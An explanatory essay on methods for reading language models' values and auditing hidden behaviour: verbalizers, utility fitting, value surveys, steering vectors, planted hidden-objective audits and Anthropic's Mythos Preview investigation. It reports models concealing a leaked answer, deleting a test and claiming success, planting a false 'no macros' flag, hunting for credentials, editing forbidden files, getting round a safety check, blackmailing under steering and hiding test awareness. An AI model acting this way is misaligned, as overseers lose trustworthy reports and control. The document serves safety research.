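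Anthropic's version also reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and can miss information that is clearer in other layers. For six of the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing recovered the secret word more reliably from an early layer, even though they had trained the verbalizer on a later one. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once improved its results on these models. Adding layers may not help with information that a model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even though other tools can detect it.

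## Working out what a model values

An activation verbalizer describes what a model represents at one moment, but identifying the model's values requires evidence from many situations. Researchers therefore use many prompts to compare the model's stated values, its choices and what its activations represent.

A model's stated values can differ from the values its choices imply. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, may deny preferring people from one country to people from another when asked. But in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave it a long series of choices between outcomes, and its answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

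Economists call a preference "stated" if they ask a person for it and "revealed" if they infer it from what the person does. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preferences, because the model only picks an answer and the answer has no real consequences. The model's choices still provide information that its declared principles don't, but they are more like answers to a questionnaire than real decisions.

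### Values in everyday conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined which values come up in ordinary use. The study drew a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, about 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model removed conversations that depended mainly on facts, which left 308,210. Human reviewers checked a sample of these decisions and found 94 per cent correct.

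Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the remaining conversations and listed the values in the assistant's replies. For users, it listed only the values they stated directly, to protect their privacy. For the assistant, Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, even if the assistant doesn't state it. For example, if a user complains that a job isn't what they expected, the label might be "personal agency" for a reply that suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" for one that suggests using the job to build new skills.

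The program found 3,307 different values in the assistant's replies. To organise them, the researchers converted each value's label into a vector, used a clustering program to group similar vectors, and edited the groups' names by hand. The taxonomy has 266 small groups within 26 larger ones, under five headings: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions.

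The most common labels were "helpfulness" (23.4 per cent of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9 per cent) and "transparency" (17.4 per cent). Claude was presumably trying to help in far more than a quarter of its conversations, so these figures partly reflect how often the labelling model listed a value when it was present. They are better for comparing different kinds of conversation than for measuring how much Claude values something.

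For such comparisons, the researchers calculated how many times a value would appear in a type of task if the two were unrelated, and compared this with the actual number:

residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − share of value) × (1 − share of task))

Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 conversations are about relationship advice and 1 per cent of all conversations have the label "healthy boundaries". By chance, about two conversations should have both. If 20 do, the residual is 18 / √(2 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 13, well above the study's threshold of 4.33. The study found that "healthy boundaries" was one of the values most associated with relationship advice, and that "historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 for controversial historical events.

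A large residual doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. With the same proportions in 100,000 conversations, the residual in the example would be about 41, but the link between boundaries and relationship advice would be no stronger. The residuals show which associations are unlikely to be chance, but judging how much the task matters also requires looking at the proportions.

The users' own values also affected the results. Claude supported the user's values in about 43 per cent of all conversations and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. When the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 per cent of conversations where it was supportive and 1.2 per cent of those where it strongly resisted. If a user asks for an authentic speech and Claude helps to write one, "authenticity" may be the user's value rather than Claude's. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether this mirroring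 is appropriate or a form of flattery.

Conversations in which Claude resists are more informative about its values, because a tendency that persists when the user pushes against it is less likely to have come from the user. Strong resistance was most typical when users expressed values like "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", often while asking for harmful content. Claude was also more likely to state its values when it resisted or reframed a request, and these were mostly ethical or epistemic, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty".

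The survey also turned up possible jailbreaks, or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared only about 0.01 per cent of the time, but they clustered in particular tasks. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels are plausible descriptions, but not that the values caused the replies. Claude did the labelling, and a model trained to be helpful may tend to label another Claude model's replies as showing helpfulness. The method needs real conversations, so a developer can't use it before releasing a model.

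### Fitting a utility to many choices

Mazeika and colleagues studied whether a model's choices were consistent with one another. They described two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ²:

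probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. It is 0.5 at zero, so when two outcomes have the same average utility, a model chooses each one half the time.

Suppose the outcomes are a kayak, a car and $10,000, and every variance is 0.5, so the square root in the formula is 1. If the model chooses the car over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, the car's utility must be 1 higher than the kayak's, because Φ(1) is 0.84. If it chooses the money over the car 69 per cent of the time, the money's utility must be 0.5 higher than the car's. With the kayak at 0, the car is at 1 and the money at 1.5. The formula then predicts the model will choose the money over the kayak 93 per cent of the time.

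That prediction fails if the model actually prefers the kayak to the money, because its preferences are then circular and no set of utilities can fit them. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about conveniently, so the researchers concentrated on pairs with similar utilities and on outcomes they had rarely compared. They fitted the utilities to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted others.

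Across the 23 models tested, the predictions generally improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes had circular preferences, compared with the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. Larger models also handled gambles more consistently, with a lower average error. In the example, an even chance of the kayak or the car should have a utility of 0.5, halfway between the utilities of the two.

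The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This matters because it links the forced choices to answers the model gives in its own words. But the utilities failed to predict a substantial share of the answers, and naming a painting is far from acting as an agent with access to real tools.

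### From utilities to exchange rates

The claim about American and Japanese lives comes from asking about different numbers of people. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities:

utility of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the number of lives matters, and *b* measures the preference for that country. If *a* is the same for both countries, ten American lives are worth one Japanese life when the difference in *b* is *a* × ln(10), or 2.3 × *a*. In general,

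exchange rate = *e*^(difference in *b* / *a*)

A slight preference can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate if the model's choices depend little on quantity. With *a* at 0.1, a difference of 0.23 produces a rate of ten to one. If the variances are the same as in the kayak example, such a model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time. Most people who read "ten to one" would imagine a much stronger preference, so an exchange rate should be reported with the choices it was calculated from.

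The same method suggested that GPT-4o valued about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist life, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models tended to assign lower utility to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. Most models had similar political preferences across 150 American policy proposals, consistent with earlier reports that they lean left.

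### When the form of the question changes the answer

Models sometimes choose "A" regardless of which outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose does this when it is indifferent between the outcomes. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car. Averaging over both orders counts a constant "A" as an even split, which made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

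They also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages, with typos, with different labels for the options and in the middle of unrelated programming tasks. The utilities stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence that a model's broad ranking doesn't depend on one prompt. But a correlation over many outcomes can be high just because an asteroid strike always comes near the bottom and a large cash prize near the top. The exchange rates depend on much smaller differences, which could change without affecting the correlation much.

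In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability when they asked models about cultural values. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, for example putting "strongly disagree" first instead of "strongly agree", or asked for the number of an answer instead of its words. All the models changed some of their answers.

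On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Someone comparing a model with the people of different countries could therefore reach a different conclusion by reversing the order of the answers. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the models' inconsistency, because a country's score averages many people and can move by tiny amounts, while a model that picks one of four answers has to move by at least 0.33 if it moves at all.

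Khan and colleagues also tested models less directly, by having GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and then asking models which versions they preferred. A hiring decision seems harder to fake than a survey answer, but the results still varied with details such as whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately. Answers on some cultural dimensions were also poor predictors of answers on others, so a model that resembles one country in its attitudes to authority may not resemble it in its attitudes to risk.

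They challenged *Utility Engineering* most directly by letting the model say that it had no preference. GPT-4o then valued lives from different countries equally, unlike in the earlier result. The argument about order effects doesn't address this, because *Utility Engineering* appeared a month earlier and its tests of wording still forced the model to choose between two options.

Neither format gives the model's "true" preference. A forced choice can make a very slight preference look like a strong one. A neutral option lets a model repeat the principle that all lives are equal, which its training probably encouraged but which it may not follow when it has to choose. The better format depends on how people will use the model. A chatbot can decline to rank people by nationality, but a system that ranks patients for scarce organs can't put them all first, so its forced choices matter even if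 the preferences behind them are slight.

### Directions for traits and emotions

Researchers can also look for a trait in the model's activations instead of asking the model questions. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in those activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. To find the vector for flattery, a program uses the description to produce replies that flatter the user and replies that don't, then subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, as in the Paris example.

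Developers can steer with the vector to strengthen or suppress the trait, or use it as a probe to monitor the trait. This could be useful after fine-tuning, which can change a model's character in unintended ways. Steering against the trait might then correct the change without more training.

Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, a standard set of human personality traits. They could combine the vectors, for example to make a model more outgoing and less agreeable at once. Huang and colleagues doubt that a language model's score on a human personality test means much, because such tests were designed for human minds. Both can be right, since a vector for extraversion may reliably make a model's replies more outgoing even if the model has nothing like an extravert's lasting need for company.

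Sofroniew and colleagues used much the same subtraction to find the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides influencing the choices between activities described earlier, these directions affected the model's behaviour in the blackmail test. Steering the model towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering it towards "calm" made it less common.

This still doesn't make "desperate" or "calm" a value. A commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, *how emotions affect llms*, compares such experiments to psychiatric monitoring and intervention. The comparison is good because a person's mood can change what they do without changing what they care about. For example, a desperate person may steal food and still believe that stealing is wrong.

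Anthropic found that positive emotion vectors tended to increase some kinds of misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. A developer who made a model more cheerful because of the blackmail result could cause a different problem. Developers have to measure the effect of an emotion vector on each kind of behaviour, and probably again on each model.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as the model read a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The researchers conclude that these models represent utilities internally.

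### Why a readable direction isn't yet a value

Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. This warning applies to the utility probes. A model trained on human writing has to represent how people generally feel about outcomes to predict what a character will say after winning $500,000 or hearing that an asteroid is coming. A probe could pick up this information and predict the model's choices fairly well, even if the model doesn't use it to choose.

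Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. This similarity would be expected if the utilities partly reflect common opinion. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model to prefer something most people dislike, and check whether a probe fitted beforehand follows the new preference. They could also add the utility direction while the model reads about a dull outcome, and see whether it starts to choose that outcome. *Utility Engineering* reports predictions from activations but no steering of this kind.

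Even a coherent set of choices may belong to a character the model is playing. To compare models with politicians, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American public figures. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The weights were the same each time, so the difference came from the name in the prompt. The default assistant may be a more lasting character than these, but the coherence of its choices doesn't prove that.

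Suppose a developer wants to establish that a model values people's lives equally, whatever their nationality. A statement from the model that it does would be a start. Its choices should also show no preference for any nationality when the developer changes the wording, the language and the order of the options, whether or not a neutral answer is available. The same pattern should appear in tasks where nobody mentions the principle, such as drafting an evacuation plan, and when a user argues for putting one nationality first. It should also hold when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test, though the model could suspect one without showing it.

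Evidence from the activations would strengthen the case if it predicted something new. For instance, removing a direction that seems to represent equal treatment should make the evacuation plans biased, while removing random directions shouldn't.

Not every purpose requires all of this evidence. A company that wants to check whether its chatbot is polite can read a sample of its replies. Developers need more evidence when a model will act in situations they can't test in advance, because a pattern in its past answers helps predict what it will do only if whatever produced the pattern is still present in those situations.

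Some studies already compare different kinds of evidence about one model. The emotion study compared Sonnet 4.5's preferences with its activations, and *Utility Engineering* compared forced choices with open answers and with activations. Neither checked its results against the values the same model expresses in everyday conversations. That comparison would help show whether preferences from a questionnaire matter in ordinary use.

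A value that is stable across prompts can still change with training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. On new questions, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open answers that matched the option with the highest utility for the model fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, which suggests that the new preferences partly carried over to open answers.

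In a separate test, larger models gave low utilities to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. The researchers don't take this as evidence that current models actively resist such changes. A developer who retrains a model has to measure its values again, even if the earlier version passed every test.

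## Using the tools to investigate a model

Someone who audits a model for hidden or unintended behaviour rarely knows what to look for. She can't train a probe for a goal that nobody has thought of, and a questionnaire about values will miss anything its questions don't cover. She has to talk to the model, form suspicions, choose tools to test them and decide when the evidence is good enough. To check whether such audits work, researchers need models whose problems they already know, so they deliberately make some models misbehave.

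### An objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the model with this objective, describe two stages of training. The first stage trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that doesn't exist. The paper supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the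 model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

To explain why a model puts chocolate in unlikely recipes, an investigator has to connect this with its other odd habits and discover that the model thinks they will earn a high score. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, where a search can turn up the invented paper. An outsider auditing a commercial model doesn't have that data.

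### Agents with and without a verbalizer

A team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so researchers began to give the job to AI agents. In 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an agent audit this model. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

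Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out audits with different sets of tools because it didn't already know about the 2025 exercise. An audit succeeded only if its final report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the audited model knew they were documented errors of reward models.

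Agents could find the cause just by talking to the model and reading descriptions of its activations, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the verbalizer over the reply. The habit appeared in some descriptions as a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the recipes to everything else.

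The verbalizer also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the pre-training documents did better than agents that could search everything. The agents seemed to expect misbehaviour to come from post-training, and they searched mostly the post-training data when they had access to it. With only the pre-training documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once, so the verbalizer did not help them.

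This is a good result for the verbalizer, but the researchers had an advantage that ordinary auditors would lack. They placed the verbalizer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers at Anthropic's usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, often named particular biases but not the reward model behind them. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use might have to train several verbalizers for different layers. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented paper. This helps explain how its descriptions could sometimes name the Oxford study, though a real auditor would also start from a copy.

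The grades also call for some caution, because Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports and the researchers had extended the earlier marking scheme to credit evidence from a model's activations. That change favours agents with tools that supply such evidence. It still seems fair, since the source of the evidence doesn't affect whether a diagnosis is correct, and the researchers adjusted the scheme until its results agreed with their own judgement of 22 reports.

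### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which of them work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger test by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each play a fictional assistant with one of 14 unwanted behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

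The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. They trained two on 3,000 example conversations, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and two on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Because the models' answers often revealed the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to reveal it. They trained one model of each pair to imitate evasive answers, and the other with a method that also penalised admissions, which made it harder to get the model to reveal the behaviour.

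The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The test is lenient, because a real investigator with ten theories would still have to find out which one was true.

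The most useful tools worked from outside the model. One, called prefilling, writes the first words of the model's reply. Another gets the model to write the user's next message, and a third gives it raw text to continue without a chat format. These methods can bring out things a model has learned not to say as an assistant. None of the three methods improved on chat when the agent had to write all the inputs itself. When a second language model wrote a varied batch of inputs and returned all the results, success rose to 51.6 per cent with prefilling, 53.2 per cent with user messages and 58.0 per cent with raw text.

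Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only on some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, five such tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the average stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stronger secrecy training, agents with these tools did three to four percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

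One of the better results for interpretability involved a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever someone mentioned a specific law. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. The batch versions of prefilling and raw text did better, with 15 successes each. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop and adjust their tools, so it is a favourable case.

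### Why a working tool may not help an investigator

Before running the agents, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues. Some tools that did well on this check made little difference to the agents, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of raw-text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent also wasted prefilling by writing openings that the model would probably have produced anyway. The batch versions avoided both problems by doing the work for the agent.

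A tool can also lead the agent away from a method that was working. Steering the models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have. The agent spent its time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in long simulated conversations, had mixed effects. With them, the agent caught a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it caught excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked the models fewer questions itself.

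The hardest step was turning a clue into the right theory. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent used Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have understood the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues agree that the gap between finding a clue and understanding it may narrow as agents improve, so their ranking of tools may not last.

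The kind of training mattered as much as the tools. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, nine of 12 added tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a goal that emerged by accident in a commercial model would be more like these hard cases or the easy ones. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones in one respect, because such narrow training changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations.

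### Investigating Claude Mythos Preview

Investigators of a commercial model have no known right answer to check their findings against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's use of its tools on such a model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but early versions had sometimes taken reckless shortcuts when a task was difficult, and in rare cases had tried to cover them up. The company saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with those early versions.

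Interpretability mostly helped to explain these incidents after other methods had found them. Anthropic's researchers tested the model for 24 hours before staff could use it in coding tools. Those tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which the company found only by monitoring employees' use of the model. The investigators then analysed the transcripts using sparse autoencoder features, emotion directions and an activation verbalizer.

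The investigators also used features to search for new problems during training. They chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. This rule also flags many transcripts that show no problem, so Claude sorted the results into groups. The investigators discarded the groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

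In one flagged transcript, the model was told to delete some files, but a bug in the training exercise had left it without the tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt became active as it did so. This was a valid solution, so a check of the output alone would probably have found no problem. But rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might have taught it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. Although the model had done little harm, the flag was useful because it drew attention to the faulty exercise. Anthropic sometimes fixed such problems but never trained the model against the features.

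### The leaked answer

In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without reporting what had happened. It also gave the number a wider confidence interval than it needed, reasoning in writing that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

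A person reading the log could have caught this cover-up, since the model had written down its reason. The internal evidence helped show whether the model had gone looking for the answer. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model found the answer by accident. The evidence is modest, because an autoencoder may lack the feature that would have shown the model was looking for it.

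When the model then wrote that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features for rationalising theft were active. This suggested to Anthropic's investigators that the model regarded the statement as a somewhat disingenuous excuse, which is a bolder conclusion than their previous one. But the statement was true by Anthropic's own account, and a feature labelled from passages about thieves might respond whenever someone explains how they came to have something they shouldn't.

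Internal evidence added more in a case where the log contained an innocent explanation. The model had found a way to change files it had no permission to edit, and it designed the change to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, it gave the technically plausible reason that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. As it ran the clean-up, a feature for strategic manipulation was active and the verbalizer's description referred to avoiding detection. Together these are good reason to doubt the comment, though neither proves that the model intended to deceive.

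Features and descriptions can support different interpretations of the same behavior. In another session, a safety check stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model then wrote a new script that left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy and breaking policy were active, but the descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features tracked the model getting around a check, whether or not it thought this was wrong. An investigator who had only the features might have concluded that the model was knowingly being deceptive.

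### A false label in a script

During training, Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited macros, Python and scripts. At the top of its script, it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" but never used the variable. The verbalizer's descriptions of those tokens mentioned a marker for potential checkers and a possible attempt to avoid detection. The model's written text contained no reasoning about a grader.

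This example is weaker than it first seems. A programmer who saw that variable in a script full of macros would probably guess its purpose. The verbalizer might have produced the same guess from what the activations contained about the script. Anthropic didn't test whether the model's representation of a grader affected what the model wrote.

In a similar case, a model had to make five failing software tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions at about 10 per cent of the tokens referred to a grader, and some included worries about a penalty for the deletion. No sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader was active. The investigators trusted the descriptions because the theme came up so often, and suspected that their autoencoder was too small to have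 learned the feature.

They may be right, but repetition is weaker evidence here than usual. The prompt included a sentence saying that most of the model's reward depended on making the tests pass, and the descriptions could keep mentioning grading for that reason alone. A better test would be to remove that sentence and see whether the references to a grader disappeared.

### Turning a warning up and down

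In another session, a user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed to do so before. The model then searched the computer for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points, most strongly when the model proposed its riskiest step. Features for persisting after failure and changing approach were also active.

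An obvious fix is to suppress the feature. Astral Codex Ten writes that when Anthropic blocked such features, the model became even more aggressive, because it needed them for thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". But the system card reports that in this session, with the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and tried to do the task by ordinary means.

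When Anthropic strengthened the feature for risky code, the model stopped searching, often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic had expected that the change might produce more risky behaviour. In some other settings, moderate steering made the unwanted action more common, but stronger steering made it less common because the model refused.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a kind of action and the idea that the action is bad. At low strength it mainly brings the action to mind, and at high strength the disapproval outweighs this. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all unpleasant, such as "disgusted", which supports this explanation. But the similarity was slight, at 0.13 for the closest three on a scale where 1 means an identical direction. The refusals are better evidence for the explanation.

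So a developer can't predict from a feature's label what steering with it will do. The finding mentioned earlier, that positive emotions can increase misbehaviour in Mythos Preview, came from another steering experiment. Anthropic's researchers took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think and more likely to take destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

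The researchers found the same pattern without steering. Directions for pleasant emotions were more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think in an otherwise similar transcript, and directions for careful, analytical personalities were less active. This agreement matters because steering can push a model into states it would never reach on its own.

### How often the model suspected a test

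Anthropic's main test of Mythos Preview's alignment used simulated conversations, so the company needed to know how often the model recognised that they were simulated. Its researchers built a probe from matched pairs of prompts, with only one prompt in each pair mentioning a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with what the verbalizer's descriptions suggested.

Anthropic therefore relied mostly on the descriptions. After removing conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, its researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. In most of the clear cases, the model's text never expressed this awareness. Astral Codex Ten attributes a range of 8 to 17 per cent to the probe, but these figures include judgements of the descriptions and the model's own text.

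The company also reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Both percentages can be right because one counts turns and the other counts transcripts. If each turn had a 7.6 per cent chance of showing suspicion, independently of the others, a four-turn conversation would have a 27 per cent chance of showing it at least once. The model showed some awareness of being tested in most complete investigations, which can contain many conversations, though in some of them the investigator had discussed the test with the model at the end.

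For comparison, the descriptions indicated suspicion in seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, so a high rate of false alarms is unlikely in ordinary work. This result is less informative about dramatic situations, because the verbalizer might also mistake a real emergency for a test.

In four examples the researchers published, the probe and the descriptions agreed. One involved a simulated credit union customer whose questions hinted at thoughts of suicide. In its written reasoning, the model described the customer as someone who might be in distress, and it gently offered a crisis line. The descriptions referred to an AI safety test. If the descriptions were right, the written reasoning left out any mention of a test, which an evaluator would badly want to know about even though the reply was good.

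To find out whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour, the researchers took an early version and weakened the directions that represented awareness of a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and the idea of behaving differently when observed. As controls, they used directions from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Weakening the three directions made the model write about tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

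Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1 per cent of the model's awareness or all of it. Stronger steering wouldn't settle this, because the researchers had already steered the model about as strongly as they could without making its output strange. Making the tests more realistic would help more.

### Comparing a model before and after training

To find out where a bad habit came from, an investigator can compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Both versions process the same text, and the investigator subtracts the earlier version's activation from the later one's. If the earlier version gives (2, 1, 4) and the later one gives (2, 3, 4), the difference is (0, 2, 0). If a similar difference appears on texts about football, tax and cookery, training has probably added something general to the model. The investigator can then use a lens or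 a verbalizer to interpret that difference, as in the Taboo experiments described earlier.

This works well after narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare activations this way, and that it identified the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than prompting methods did. The method is harder to use on a commercial assistant because post-training covers thousands of subjects and changes many things at once.

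For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared behaviour as well as activations. Its researchers cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the bad action and let both the base model and the final model continue. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but was somewhat less likely to conceal things or take destructive actions. Many of these behaviours were therefore possible before post-training, which strengthened some of them.

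The comparison may overstate how often the base model misbehaves, and this flaw is hard to avoid. A base model continues whatever text it gets, and these texts came from an assistant that was about to misbehave. Small signs of that in the text may have made the base model more likely to misbehave too.

The activations explained less than the researchers had hoped. Directions for emotions were about equally active in the two models, while those for careful personalities were more active in the final one, which fits a model that has learned to think before it acts. But a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and could do so even when the feature was just as active as before, so the researchers couldn't attribute the new habits to particular features.

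Searching the training data for commands and phrases from the bad transcripts was much simpler and sometimes worked better. In some cases, the researchers found examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour. A few faulty training exercises may explain those habits better than a general change in the model's character, and developers can correct such exercises without understanding the features.

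### Who can run these checks

Anthropic owned the training data and ran the model, so it could search the data and record the model's activations. It offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive work on computer security. Andon Labs and other outside organisations contributed to the alignment assessment, but Anthropic describes their contributions as behavioural. The readings of features and descriptions came from Anthropic, which had built both the model and the tools.

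Outsiders can do much more with open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. They can train probes, steer the model and record every activation. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B. They have published their 56 models, a second set based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and the investigating agent, so other research groups can test new tools on the same planted behaviours and compare results.

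Some tools now require even less equipment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained natural language autoencoders for several popular open models. People can get descriptions of activations through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, without training a verbalizer themselves. A student can use it to look for signs that an open model's activations represent a prompt as a possible test, but she can't do this with Claude.

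Weights alone don't give outsiders everything Anthropic had. The agents that audited the model with the hidden objective did very well when they could search the right training documents, which outsiders can do only with fully open models such as OLMo.

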